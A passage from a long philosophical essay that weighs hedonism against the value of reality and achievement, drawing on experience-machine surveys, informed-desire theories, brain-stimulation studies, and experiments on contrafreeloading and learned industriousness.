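Rowland has a different explanation of why so many people choose the machine for Boris. In Weijers's story, the machine is far more enjoyable than reality, and people can value reality for its own sake while valuing a large amount of pleasure more. Rowland asks us to imagine someone who is lonely, in constant pain and achieving nothing, and who can escape only by plugging in. We can recommend the machine to her and still think that she loses something by leaving reality. De Brigard's results fit this explanation, because far more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

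To test it, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. His best experiences now came half from the machine and half from reality. The machine would never break down, and he would die if he refused to choose. Of 81 people recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. The other eight chose the machine, but seven of them gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

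Rowland's result is compatible with Weijers's because their questions test different thresholds for how much extra pleasure a person would need before giving up a real life. Rowland's question tests whether people would need any extra pleasure at all, and 90% of respondents seem to. Weijers's tests whether they would need more than his machine offers, which seems to be true of about 45%. We can't simply subtract one percentage from the other, since one study used students and the other used online workers. But the results suggest that many people would give up some pleasure for a real life, though not as much as Weijers's machine offers.

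According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rowland's study has a serious flaw. If Boris is equally happy in both lives, a hedonist will say that the two lives are equally good for him, but respondents could not choose that answer.

Rowland replies that respondents also had to explain their choices. Of the 73 who chose reality, most said that reality matters in itself, and only one said that the choice made no difference. If all 81 respondents had been indifferent, about 40 should have chosen each life. The reply is convincing about people who think the two lives are exactly equal, but it doesn't deal with people who merely suspect that the lives might not be equal.

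### Identical lives and the free extra

Roger Crisp and Eden Lin each use an equal comparison to argue about hedonism directly. Crisp describes a life full of pleasure, love and courage in which someone writes a great novel and makes important scientific discoveries. He then describes a life that feels exactly the same from the inside but takes place in an experience machine. Lin turns a comparison of this kind into an argument:

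1. Two people, A and B, have lives that feel exactly the same, but B spends his life in an experience machine.
2. A is better off than B.
3. If hedonism is true, A is not better off than B.
4. So hedonism is false.

Nobody in this story switches lives, so status quo bias doesn't apply. The argument also doesn't depend on whether anyone would plug in. Its second step needs support, and Rowland's survey seems to provide some.

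Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that moral judgment interferes with these comparisons. Crisp's novelist gives the world a book and some scientific discoveries, while the person in the machine gives it nothing. Readers may notice that the first life is more admirable or more useful and conclude that it is better *for the person living it*. Lin tries to reduce this effect in his version by stipulating that nobody cares about or depends on the man in the machine. Rowland told survey participants to ignore everyone except Boris, though they may not have managed to.

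A study by Kelly Inglis (2021) has the same problem, but worse. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that gives constant pleasure, something like the high from heroin, without any virtual world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should want to bring about. This could mean that people don't think pleasure is all that makes a life good. But the question was about what we should do with everyone, so people may have given a moral answer, and some may just have found the idea disgusting or imagined that the machine would be boring.

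Weijers and Nicholls (2018) raise a different objection, which they call the "freebie" problem. Nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true. In the identical-lives case, a person gives up no pleasure by choosing reality, so even a hedonist with slight doubts has a reason to choose it.

Suppose a woman is 95% confident in hedonism but thinks that, if she is wrong, a real life is worth 10 points more than a simulated one. On average, reality is then worth half a point to her. She should choose it when the two lives are equally pleasant, but she should choose the machine if it offers more than half a point of extra pleasure. She would give the same answer to Rowland's question as someone who would give up a great deal of happiness for a real life.

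Weijers and Nicholls show that the same kind of argument can be made against other theories. Suppose someone believes that nothing but getting what she wants makes her life go well. If she had to choose between a happy life and a miserable one in which she got equally much of what she wanted, she should choose the happy one in case her theory is wrong. That choice wouldn't refute her theory.

This is a good objection to using people's choices as evidence, but Lin's argument is about a judgment of which life is better. The woman who is 95% confident in hedonism should choose the real life, but if asked whether A is better off than B, she should say "probably not". Weijers and Nicholls think choosing a life and judging it better usually amount to the same thing. That may be true of how people answer surveys, and Rowland did ask what Boris should choose. But someone who thinks carefully about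 Lin's case can distinguish the two.

It would also be odd if most of Rowland's respondents were hedging. They said that reality matters in itself, not that it might. And hedging can't explain why 84% of Weijers's students turned down Nozick's machine, because that machine offers a great deal of extra pleasure, which the woman in the example would have accepted. (Status quo bias may explain some of those refusals, but that is a different objection.)

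Weijers and Nicholls recommend returning to cases in which people have to give up some pleasure to get reality. They suggest describing two people whose lives are unlike the respondent's. One lives happily in a machine and never finds out, and the other lives in reality and is only slightly happier than not. Respondents would rate how good each life was for the person living it, from 1 to 10. They could rate the lives as equally good, and any difference between the ratings would show how strongly they preferred one to the other.

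### Who else is in the real world

People might also refuse the machine because it would separate them from people they love. Weijers (2018) asked online respondents in the United States to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine where they would meet improved versions of their favourite people, but no real people. Of 140 respondents, 42% said that accepting would be the best thing to do for themselves. Another 101 read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, so the respondent would have no contact with them either way. In that group, 68% said they should accept.

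Weijers concludes that people value reality much less once they have lost their existing relationships. This seems right, but there are two possible explanations. People may value contact with reality mainly because real people are part of it. Or a world without friends or family may be a miserable place to live, in which case the respondents chose the machine for the same reason De Brigard's students preferred it to prison. A hedonist would expect the second explanation to be enough. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two, although a version that guaranteed respondents cheerful new friends in reality might.

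In the first story, 42% were willing to plug in, more than twice the 16% Weijers found among students in 2012, even though he calls this story basically a clean version of Nozick's. The later respondents were not all students, and the new story promised a life without health problems, so it's hard to know what made the difference. People who had felt depressed during the past week and people interested in virtual reality were more willing to plug in. The link with depression makes sense if people compare the machine with their actual lives. But Weijers warns that he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these connections may be due to chance.

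De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds fear of risk to status quo bias as an explanation of why people refuse to enter the machine. He also points to virtual worlds like Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. This is evidence that people can care about what happens in a simulation. But Second Life users know they are in one, and most of the characters they talk to are controlled by real people. They can therefore make real friends there, whereas someone in Nozick's tank would only believe she had made them.

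Most of this evidence comes from asking people about choices they will never face. Economists often prefer *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from actual choices, and Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte take this approach in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* (2023). But nobody can offer a volunteer a lifetime in a perfect machine, so any real choice has to be much smaller. A person might pay a few dollars to avoid being deceived about something minor and still plug in for a lifetime of bliss, or might decline to pay and still refuse to plug in.

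Most people seem to prefer a real life to a simulated one that is no happier. Rowland's 90% is the best evidence for this, and although it comes from a single small survey, bias towards the status quo can't easily explain it. It is much less clear how much happiness people would give up for reality. The share who choose the machine rises when real life gets worse or when their friends are no longer in it, which is reasonable if they value several things. But it also rises when an experimenter refines the scenario or asks about a stranger, and Löhr found that even philosophers can answer differently from one version to the next.

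## Whether fully informed people would choose alike

The people who answered the experience machine surveys had never been inside one, so their answers may vary because they were guessing. People who really knew both kinds of life might all give the same answer. Several philosophers have proposed that the rational choice is the one a person would make with full knowledge and clear thinking. An example in David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) shows the appeal of this view. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Marrying him would do her no good, but she presumably wouldn't want to if she knew.

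If everyone who knew both lives chose discovery over the joy of discovery, then Helen, who ranks lives by pleasure alone, could learn from facts and experience which to choose, without having to be brought up to care about discovery. If the informed choosers disagreed, the test would give different answers for different people.

### Judges who have tried both

Plato used a test of this kind in Book IX of the *Republic*. Socrates describes lovers of wisdom, lovers of honour and lovers of money, each of whom says that his own life is the most pleasant. Socrates thinks the best judge is the philosopher, who has the most experience, intelligence and skill in argument. The philosopher has known the pleasures of gain since childhood, and people honour him when he succeeds, as they do the rich and the brave. But a lover of money may never have experienced the pleasure of learning how things are.

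The weakness is that the philosopher has enjoyed money only as a philosopher would. A merchant who has spent forty years building up a fleet may feel something on closing a deal that a rich philosopher never feels. If so, the philosopher, like the merchant, has experienced only one of these lives.

Mill's competent judges, whose majority preference decides which of two pleasures is more desirable, face the same difficulty. Mill also noticed that some people who have known the higher pleasures give them up for lower ones. He answered in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that these people have usually lost the ability to enjoy the higher kind. In most people, he wrote, the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", which dies from lack of nourishment as well as from hostile influences. Young people whose work and company give it no exercise soon lose it, and then turn to the only pleasures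 they can still get or enjoy.

This is plausible, but it lets Mill disqualify any judge who disagrees with him. Suppose a scientist takes Greg Stock's pill after ten years in a laboratory and reports that the pill is better. Mill could say that she has lost her capacity for science. To say so fairly, he would need evidence of the loss other than her preference, such as an inability to follow arguments she used to follow.

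His admission also makes experience less of an alternative to upbringing than it seemed. If the capacity dies without care, the competent judges are people whose families, teachers and colleagues provided that care. Plato's test has the same limit as Mill's, because it compares only pleasures.

### Brandt's procedure

The American philosopher Richard Brandt did without the panel of judges. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he asked what would happen to each person's own desires in a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. It works roughly like this:

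1. Take one of the person's desires or aversions.
2. Collect the available facts that would strengthen or weaken it if she thought about them. These are facts that the science of her day accepts or that public evidence supports.
3. Have her picture those facts as vividly as possible, again and again, at moments when they bear on the desire.
4. Let nothing but the facts influence her. Nobody praises or scolds her, impresses her with his authority, or tells her what is good or shameful.
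5. If the desire would survive this, it is rational. If it would fade, it is irrational. A desire that she lacks now but would acquire in this way is rational too.

Nobody has to go through the whole process for the definition to apply, because it concerns what *would* happen.

Suppose a man has feared dogs since one bit him when he was four. Every time he meets a dog, he reminds himself how few bite, and after some months the fear has gone, so by Brandt's definition it was irrational. Now suppose a scientist wants to make discoveries mainly because her father praised her only when she won prizes. If she repeatedly pictures how she came to want this, the desire might fade, or she might find that she still badly wants to know how proteins fold. Brandt's procedure doesn't let us predict which will happen. It also can't make different people agree, since each person starts from their own desires.

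Facts can also affect a person's desires without giving him a reason to change them. A man who kept vividly picturing what goes on in his friends' intestines might lose his taste for dinner parties, but that wouldn't show it was irrational to enjoy them. A scientist who repeatedly imagined the joy of the pill might start to crave it, as someone who has just quit smoking craves a cigarette when he pictures one. Brandt could exclude such effects by saying which influences count as reasons, but he designed the procedure to avoid having to say this.

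His theory of desire makes the problem worse. He and Silverstein think desires grow stronger when acting on them brings happiness. If so, repeated exposure to the facts about a very pleasant pill will probably strengthen the desire for it, whether or not pleasure is all that matters.

The restriction to the science of the day also causes problems. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate by the pseudonymous writer gwern, Don Loeb thought the restriction would make a person's good depend implausibly on when she lived. But without it, she would have to know everything, which makes it much harder to say what she would want.

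### Whether rational people have to agree

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, reads Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) as claiming that there are reasons for action only if all fully rational agents would come to want the same things, and that we can be fairly confident they would. Such agents have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. They imagine their options properly, aren't suffering from depression or apathy, and try to make their desires coherent.

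Smith means agreement about what kinds of thing to want. If Ann and Bob both want Ann to get the larger slice of cake, they want the same event, but they don't agree in Smith's sense, because Ann wants cake for herself and Bob doesn't want it for himself. If every rational agent wanted only his own pleasure, they would agree in Smith's sense, even though each wanted a different person to be pleased.

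Smith also deals cleverly with differences in taste by treating a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, and you may prefer wine to beer, but you can both agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar.

Sobel replies that some preferences don't work like this, and he borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. However, he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Gibbard calls the first preference a taste and the second an ideal. Yudkowsky's attitude to the pill looks like an ideal, because he wants to refuse it however much fun it would be. If Helen regards the choice between science and bliss as a matter of taste, she and Yudkowsky disagree about what kind of preference is involved as well as which life to live. Rational agents would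 have to agree on both which preferences are ideals and which ideals to have.

Sobel adds that people can hold an ideal without thinking that reason demands it. Someone may be determined to be a scientist whatever happens, and not think her sister irrational for wanting something else. Fully informed people would all choose alike only if every ideal of this kind disappeared.

He also thinks it absurd that our reasons should depend on universal agreement. Smith's first claim implies that if one perfectly rational person wanted different things, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream she liked over one that disgusted her.

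David Lewis made no such demand in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989). He held roughly that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it, meaning to want to want it, under ideal conditions, which for him meant imagining it as fully as possible. This leaves open who "we" are. Lewis did not rule out that different populations would value different things even under these conditions, in which case values would hold only for particular populations.

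Smith thought that this kind of relativity was incompatible with objective morality, and that even agreement among everyone alive would not remove it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines that everyone wants only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would still be an accident, because they could have wanted something else. So the agreement has to include every possible being who reasons well. Otherwise, as Sobel puts it, it would be "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

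In the same paper, Smith says that he failed to show that such beings would agree. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find reasons to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon comes to believe that morality rests on principles people could agree to. To say that one of them reasoned badly, Smith would have to explain which premises deserve belief. But he can't pick the premises that lead to what ideal reasoners would want, because that is what he is trying to find out. In 1994 he had blamed disagreement on group-think and intellectual arrogance, but he now says that he couldn't define these without assuming the answer. The same would be true of Helen and Sam, who gives weight to achievement. If both have heard every argument and still disagree, we need some independent sign of a mistake before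 we can say that one of them reasoned badly.

Smith now argues from what it is to be an agent. He says that some kinds of things have better and worse examples, and that one parasite is better than another if it lives off its host more successfully. An agent has the capacity to know the world and to satisfy its desires in it, so an ideal agent would have and use such capacities as reliably as possible. From this he hopes to derive moral obligations that apply to every reflective agent. But nobody else has anything at stake in the choice about Stock's pill, so obligations to other people don't settle it. A pill that filled the scientist with false beliefs would make her a worse agent, but one that left her knowledge and abilities alone might not. And since a parasite can also be an excellent example of its kind, Helen could ask why she should want to be a good example of an agent.

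### Two lives and one judge

Sobel argued in a 1994 paper that there may be no such thing as a fully informed person. The pseudonymous crazy88, in a co-written essay on the internet forum LessWrong, explains the argument's two premises: we can judge some lives only by living them, and living one of them may leave a person unable to live another without bias.

Both premises seem true of bliss and research. Suppose an idealised scientist spends thirty years in a laboratory and then thirty years in induced bliss, remembering everything. She may welcome the bliss as a rest, or she may hate wasting what she has learned. If the bliss comes first, the laboratory is likely to seem drab, because she will compare every small success with the memory of something far more intense. She can't correct for this by repeating the research, because she would already know what there was to discover.

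Sobel considers giving her amnesia after each life, so that she lives each one without comparing it to the other, and restoring all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life she led with quite different values may be very unlike leading it, and Sobel suspects that the process could drive her mad. Remembering bliss also differs from feeling it, so her memory might make the bliss seem duller than it was, or leave her with a craving that makes it seem better.

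Even if a fully informed person stays sane, having experienced much better lives may make her a poor adviser. Sobel worries that someone who had known perfection would see an ordinary life as we might see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. After years of bliss, she might conclude the same about a perfectly contented scientist.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with similar choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, or between business and the arts. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of what it contains. Norlin's (1995) review of the paper sets out Rosati's objections to an "Ideal Advisor", a fully informed version of a person, who knows what is good for her.

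One problem is that the person may not care what this advisor wants. To understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends, the advisor has to feel for those friends. If the woman has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Helen could say the same if her advisor recommended research. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that people like to connect a person's good with her motives because it is otherwise hard to see why she should care about her good. An advisor who is too unlike her breaks that connection.

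Rosati's other objection is that such an advisor may be impossible. To appreciate research fully, the advisor has to be bothered by not knowing something, but to appreciate bliss fully, she may have to be able to stop being bothered. Someone who could take on either character completely would have no settled character of her own from which to prefer one life to the other. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown the advisor to be puzzling, not impossible. But the puzzle gets worse if Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), is right. Sobel thinks the limitations that these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" things as we do. For example, a discovery excites a scientist partly because she spent years not knowing the answer and might never have found it.

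Defenders of informed preferences usually respond by weakening their theory's requirements. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, calls the fully informed version "untenable" and defends a version based on preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgement. How much they need to know can vary with the person and the choice. Gwern proposes letting the judge make mistakes, since every moral theory has to tolerate some. One reader of Gwern's summary suggests that if informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives is better for her, we should say that neither is.

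An essay co-written by Crazy88 proposes a parliament in which versions of a person who have developed in different ways vote and trade with each other. It is meant for Yudkowsky's scheme, in which an advanced AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on it where their wishes converge. With a parliament, no single mind has to live every life, but some members will therefore vote on lives they don't understand.

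These are sensible ways to keep the idea of an informed preference, but they all make agreement less likely. Helen can prefer pleasure and Sam research even though each knows plenty about what the other prefers. On Fumagalli's account, both preferences could be informed.

It may be a mistake to ask which life an informed person would prefer. Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who could become a philosopher in Oxford or a fiddler in Sweden, and who would prefer whichever life she ended up with. He concludes that what matters is how she would feel about each life while leading it, not how she would compare it with the other. On this view, no one has to judge the two lives from outside. But the view also strengthens the case for taking the pill, because a pill that can produce bliss can presumably make a person delighted to have taken it.

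### What the lever shows

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported that rats would press a lever to send a small current through an electrode in their own brains. In later experiments some rats pressed thousands of times an hour. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy found in 1965 that when rats could use a food lever and a stimulation lever for only an hour a day, some spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. People sometimes treat these experiments as a test of informed choice. If animals that have tried both food and stimulation choose stimulation, perhaps people who had tried both research and bliss would choose bliss.

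But repeated pressing doesn't show that the rats judged the current best, or even that they enjoyed it. The few human patients are more informative because they could say what the stimulation felt like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, gave some patients electrodes and a box of buttons. In 1963 he described a man with narcolepsy who pressed one button frantically. The man said he felt as if he were building up to an orgasm and kept pressing to reach it, but never did. Another man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that wasn't his favorite. It made him feel that he was about to remember something, and he grew irritable because he never could.

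In 1972 Heath and Charles Moan reported on a gay man whom they were trying to make heterosexual, an experiment that few people would defend today. He pressed a button that electrically stimulated his brain as many as 1,500 times in three hours, and protested when they took it away. He reported pleasure, warmth and alertness, so the stimulation probably felt good. But he also described a growing sexual urge, and it is hard to tell how much the pleasure and the urge each contributed to the pressing.

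Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a clearer case in 1986. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a woman to relieve chronic pain, and it also produced erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She asked her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back. In Lewis's terms, she wanted the stimulation but did not want to want it, so she didn't value it.

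Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, explains such cases by distinguishing "wanting", the pull that makes an animal go after something, from "liking", the pleasure it gets from having it. He measures liking by watching rats' faces, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped wanting food but still liked it. They didn't eat even with food in front of them, but still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. In another experiment, he and Elliot Valenstein used an electric current to make rats want food more without liking it more. The rats ate much more, but they didn't lick their lips any more than before and, if anything, showed more disgust.

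Berridge's experiments show that an animal can work hard for something without enjoying it as much as its effort suggests. They don't prove that Olds's rats felt no pleasure, because a rat's reaction to sugar is only indirect evidence of how a current in its brain feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) also concludes that pleasure's connection with attraction varies more than many hedonists supposed. It adds that trying to observe one's own pleasure may interfere with the brain systems that represent it, so even an honest judge could have trouble reporting how good the bliss was.

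If everyone who entered a bliss machine refused to leave, they might have judged that life better, or they might just be addicted. Stock's pill is assumed to actually please the person who takes it, so the woman's misery with her electrode is not evidence against it.

### What would count as agreement

Smith originally found evidence of convergence in history. He said that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel answers that much of this agreement came from factual errors, religious authority, or arguing with people who already shared a moral vocabulary or were in no position to object. To support Smith, we would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree *because* of good reasoning, and Sobel doesn't think Smith has supplied any.

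A convincing study of the choice between bliss and research would include people raised to distrust ambition and people raised to distrust pleasure. All of them would learn to do research well and would spend a long time in bliss, half in one order and half in the other. Interviewers would wait until any craving had passed before asking participants which life they wanted and why. If most gave the same answer regardless of their upbringing and which life came first, that would be good evidence that fully informed human beings would choose alike, though not that all possible beings would.

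Nobody has done anything like this, and no existing device could safely provide the bliss. Philosophers' survey answers vary, and they are a poor substitute because philosophers know the arguments but have lived only one of the lives.

The participants would also have to agree on something fairly specific. Sobel points out that we can always find agreement if we describe desires vaguely enough. For example, perhaps every rational agent wants to live a good life. Even agreement that achievement matters for its own sake would not decide the case, because the participants might still disagree about how much it matters.

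Even if every participant chose research, teaching would still be necessary. Participants could compare a life of research with other lives only after someone had taught them to do research and to care about it enough to know what that life is like.

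## Where people's preference for meaningful effort comes from

Many people choose hard work when they could take things easy. They do crosswords and run marathons, and a few spend decades on a single research problem. This preference might be largely innate, or people might learn it from their culture or from the rewards that effort has brought them.

If the preference is innate, it should appear early in life and in every society, and perhaps in other animals, even when nobody has rewarded it. If rewards create the preference, paying people to try hard should make them choose harder tasks after the payments stop. If culture transmits it, children should copy adults who value effort, and what people want from life should vary between societies.

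These origins are more relevant to whether a person could reach the preference by reasoning than to whether it is justified, which none of them would settle. If one of them explains the whole preference, we don't need reasoning to explain why people have it.

Most of the experiments measure effort rather than meaning. Timing how long a child works at a puzzle is much easier than finding out whether she thinks it is worth doing.

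### Working for free food

In 1963 the psychologist G. D. Jensen described rats that pressed a bar for food even though they could have had the same food without working for it. Psychologists call this *contrafreeloading*. This behavior is puzzling because standard theories of learning and foraging predict that an animal will get as much food as it can for as little work as possible.

Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, distinguish a preference for working from a mere willingness to do some work while free food is still there. Their review of earlier studies, together with their own results for dogs, gives this picture:

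| What researchers found | Species |
|---|---|
| A preference for working | Starlings, red jungle fowl, crows, kea, grey parrots, giraffes, Siamese fighting fish, humans |
| A preference in some studies but not in others | Rats, pigs, domestic chickens |
| Some willingness to work (preference not assessed) | Grizzly bears, maned wolves, macaques, chimpanzees, goats, cattle, pigeons |
| No general preference | Dogs, cats |

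Rothkoff and her colleagues gave 38 pet dogs ten meals each, with half the food on a tray and half hidden among the fleece strips of a "snuffle mat". Thirty dogs went to the mat first at least once, but only one did so in eight of its ten meals, the threshold for a preference. On average, the dogs went to the mat first about a quarter of the time.

Cats are even less willing to work for food. In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) predicted that most cats would prefer to work, but none of the 17 they tested ate more from a food puzzle than from a tray of free food. Two ate almost the same amount from each, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle. In an earlier study, six laboratory cats finished all the free food before working for any, but the researchers had kept them underweight, so they may just have been hungry.

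Animals sometimes work for food when free food is available, which is called contrafreeloading. They do it less when they are hungry and when the work gets harder, which would be hard to explain if they simply loved effort. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes gerbils that prefer hard-to-reach food when all the food is hidden, but choose the easy food when they can see both. This suggests that the animals are working to find out where food is. That information is valuable to an animal whose food supply might fail, but not to a cat whose owner fills its bowl every morning. White Leghorns, a breed of laying hen, also contrafreeload less than the jungle fowl they descend from, so the tendency may be partly genetic.

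Animals may also like having some control over what happens to them. Rats in some experiments preferred pressing a lever for food to receiving it at the same rate without doing anything, a behavior called contrafreeloading. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* describes a theory that succeeding at a task is rewarding in itself because it gives the animal a sense of control. But the same paper notes that researchers have not reported contrafreeloading in the wild, so boredom in captivity could account for some of the behavior.

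A scientist's wish to make discoveries is closer to an inborn interest in finding things out than to a taste for hard work. But these experiments can't show whether a starling wants the information or the feeling of having found it, because the two nearly always occur together. Separating them takes something like Greg Stock's pill.

### Paying people to try

The psychologist Robert Eisenberger argued that animals and people can learn to value effort. His theory, as *Training Willpower* explains it, is that something that regularly comes before a reward can become rewarding itself. A dog that always hears a click before it gets a treat will come to like the click. Similarly, if hard work regularly comes before large rewards, the feeling of working hard should become attractive. Eisenberger called the result *learned industriousness*. *The pleasure of effort* describes early evidence for it.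 Rats and children who had earned rewards for something hard later worked harder and longer on a task than those who had earned them for something easy.

But an animal that keeps working may still expect to be fed. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* by telling people that the rewards were over.

The experiment involved 121 people recruited at a German university. In the first part, which took about 15 minutes, letters appeared on a screen one at a time, and participants had to spot when a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. Electrodes recorded how forcefully each participant's heart contracted, which is a sign of mental effort. After each round, participants received between 1 and 60 cents. In one group, the amount depended on how hard the round was and how much effort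 the heart measurements showed, so people who tried harder earned more even if they made mistakes. The other group received random amounts.

Everyone then did sums, choosing among five levels of difficulty. They knew they would get no more money and would not learn how well they had done. The group paid for effort chose an average level of 3.10 and the other group chose 2.87, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how good participants thought they were at maths (p = 0.029, or 0.055 without the adjustment).

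Clay and colleagues then ran five online experiments with 1,457 people, in which pay depended only on the difficulty of the memory task. The difference between the groups was significant in two of the five experiments taken individually. Across all five, the groups differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.22, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one paid for difficult work would have chosen harder sums than the other roughly 56% of the time.

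That effect is small, but fifteen minutes of small payments is very little training compared with a childhood. We can't conclude that years of training would have a proportionately larger effect, because the researchers measured only the choices people made immediately afterwards. The payments may not have taught people anything new, either. *Breaking Procrastination Down* found that well-timed feedback made effort feel more rewarding, and suggests that the feedback revived associations people had formed long before.

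Hause Lin, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues ran a similar test in *An experimental manipulation of the value of effort* (2024). They rewarded some adults for choosing hard tasks and others for performing well. Wang, Radovanovic and colleagues, summarizing the study in *Practice what you preach* (2024), wrote that the adults rewarded for effort kept choosing harder levels after the rewards stopped. Lin and his colleagues more cautiously reported limited evidence for this and mixed evidence that the effect carried over to an unrelated task.

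An unrelated task is the better test, because paying people to do a task can make them less interested in that task once the pay stops. The sweets in MacIntyre's chess example could have put the child off chess in this way.

Clay and colleagues recorded people's choices but not their feelings. Their participants may have come to enjoy effort, or they may have come to want it without liking it, in Kent Berridge's sense, because it made them anticipate a reward. They may also have learned to associate money with difficult tasks rather than with effort itself. *The pleasure of effort* reports bodily signs of pleasure during mental challenges. A hedonist could cite this finding to argue that people who choose hard sums have just found another source of pleasure.

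The experiments give some support to Silverstein's defence of hedonism, which assumes that people come to want for its own sake what has made them happy in the past. But people may learn to prefer an easy life in a similar way. In the memory task, harder rounds required more effort and produced more mistakes. Schools and employers mostly reward success, and Clay and colleagues suggest that people therefore learn to treat effort as a sign that they will fail, and avoid it. If a preference for hard work is discredited because people learned it from rewards, a preference for comfort should be discredited too.

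Other psychologists think people dislike effort regardless of what they have learned. Kukkonen and colleagues (2025) cite a large review of earlier studies as evidence that mental effort is unpleasant, and say that people reliably avoid it. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, argue that people find effort a burden but also value it. Timing may explain part of this. Marcowski, Bialaszek and Winkielman (2025) found that having to work for something made people value it less beforehand and more afterwards. People would then tend to undervalue a research career when deciding whether to start one and overvalue it when looking back.

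### What children learn from adults

Besides rewarding effort, parents and teachers talk about it and set an example. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, four- and five-year-olds watched an adult say that effort matters. The children tried for longer to open a puzzle box if the adult had also worked hard to open her own box than if she had not. Even at 18 months, children whose parents praise them for trying hard keep at difficult tasks for longer. But this second finding is a correlation, and parents may give more of that praise to toddlers who try hard anyway.

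Wang and colleagues tested what happens when adults praise effort but reward success, as schools often do. They told 80 four- and five-year-olds that trying your best is the most important thing, because it helps you learn and get better at everything. The children then looked for hidden objects in pictures. Half earned a sticker for every 24 seconds they kept looking, and half earned one for every object they found. Both groups found about 17 of 20 objects.

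Next the children got a puzzle box that supposedly had something interesting inside, and no one offered them stickers. They could ring a bell to stop at any time. The children who had earned stickers for effort kept trying longer before ringing it (p = 0.01).

All the children heard the same speech about effort, so the experiment doesn't show whether the speech made any difference. It also had no group without stickers, so we don't know whether rewarding effort made the children more persistent or rewarding success made them less so.

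The researchers had glued the box shut, so even the most persistent children could never succeed. The sums in Clay's experiments had no purpose either, and nobody told the participants whether their answers were right. These experiments teach people to try harder, but not to care about something worth achieving. *Experimental evidence that exerting effort increases meaning* (2025) reports that effort can also add to people's sense of meaning. If it does so even when the task is pointless, a person can't rely on that sense to tell her which goals are worthwhile.

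These experiments also don't show when children begin to distinguish feeling good from living well. A four-year-old can spend minutes pulling at a box without having any opinion about what makes a life good. To find out, researchers would have to describe a contented person who achieves nothing and a less contented one who does something worthwhile, and ask children of different ages which has the better life.

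### Asking people which life they want

Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues asked adults in nine countries whether they would ideally want a happy life, a meaningful life or a "psychologically rich" one. In *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, a happy life offers comfort, joy and security, and a meaningful life offers purpose and significance. A psychologically rich life is full of variety and new perspectives. The happy life was the most popular choice. Between about 7% and 17% of people, depending on the country, chose the psychologically rich one, and *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* calls them a "substantial minority".

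The wording of such questions makes the answers hard to interpret. *Individuals' Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life* used Oishi's adjectives in a survey of 707 Swedes, describing a happy life as "pleasant, stable, simple and comfortable" and a meaningful one as "purposeful, fulfilling, virtuous and dedicated". A person who wants a great deal of pleasure may not want a simple life, and an ambitious scientist may not care about being virtuous. "Fulfilling" also describes a feeling, which Stock's pill could provide.

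In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) asked nearly 13,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between lives with different levels of happiness, income, physical health, family, career success and education. On average, people preferred every kind of happiness to everything else on the list except health. Of the kinds of happiness, they preferred feeling good to being satisfied with their lives or finding what they did worthwhile. Only about 15% of respondents found any given scenario hard to believe.

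This seems to count against the claim that most people put meaning first. Career success was the item on the list closest to achievement, and on average people preferred happiness. But career success also brings money and status, so it is a poor stand-in for discovering something.

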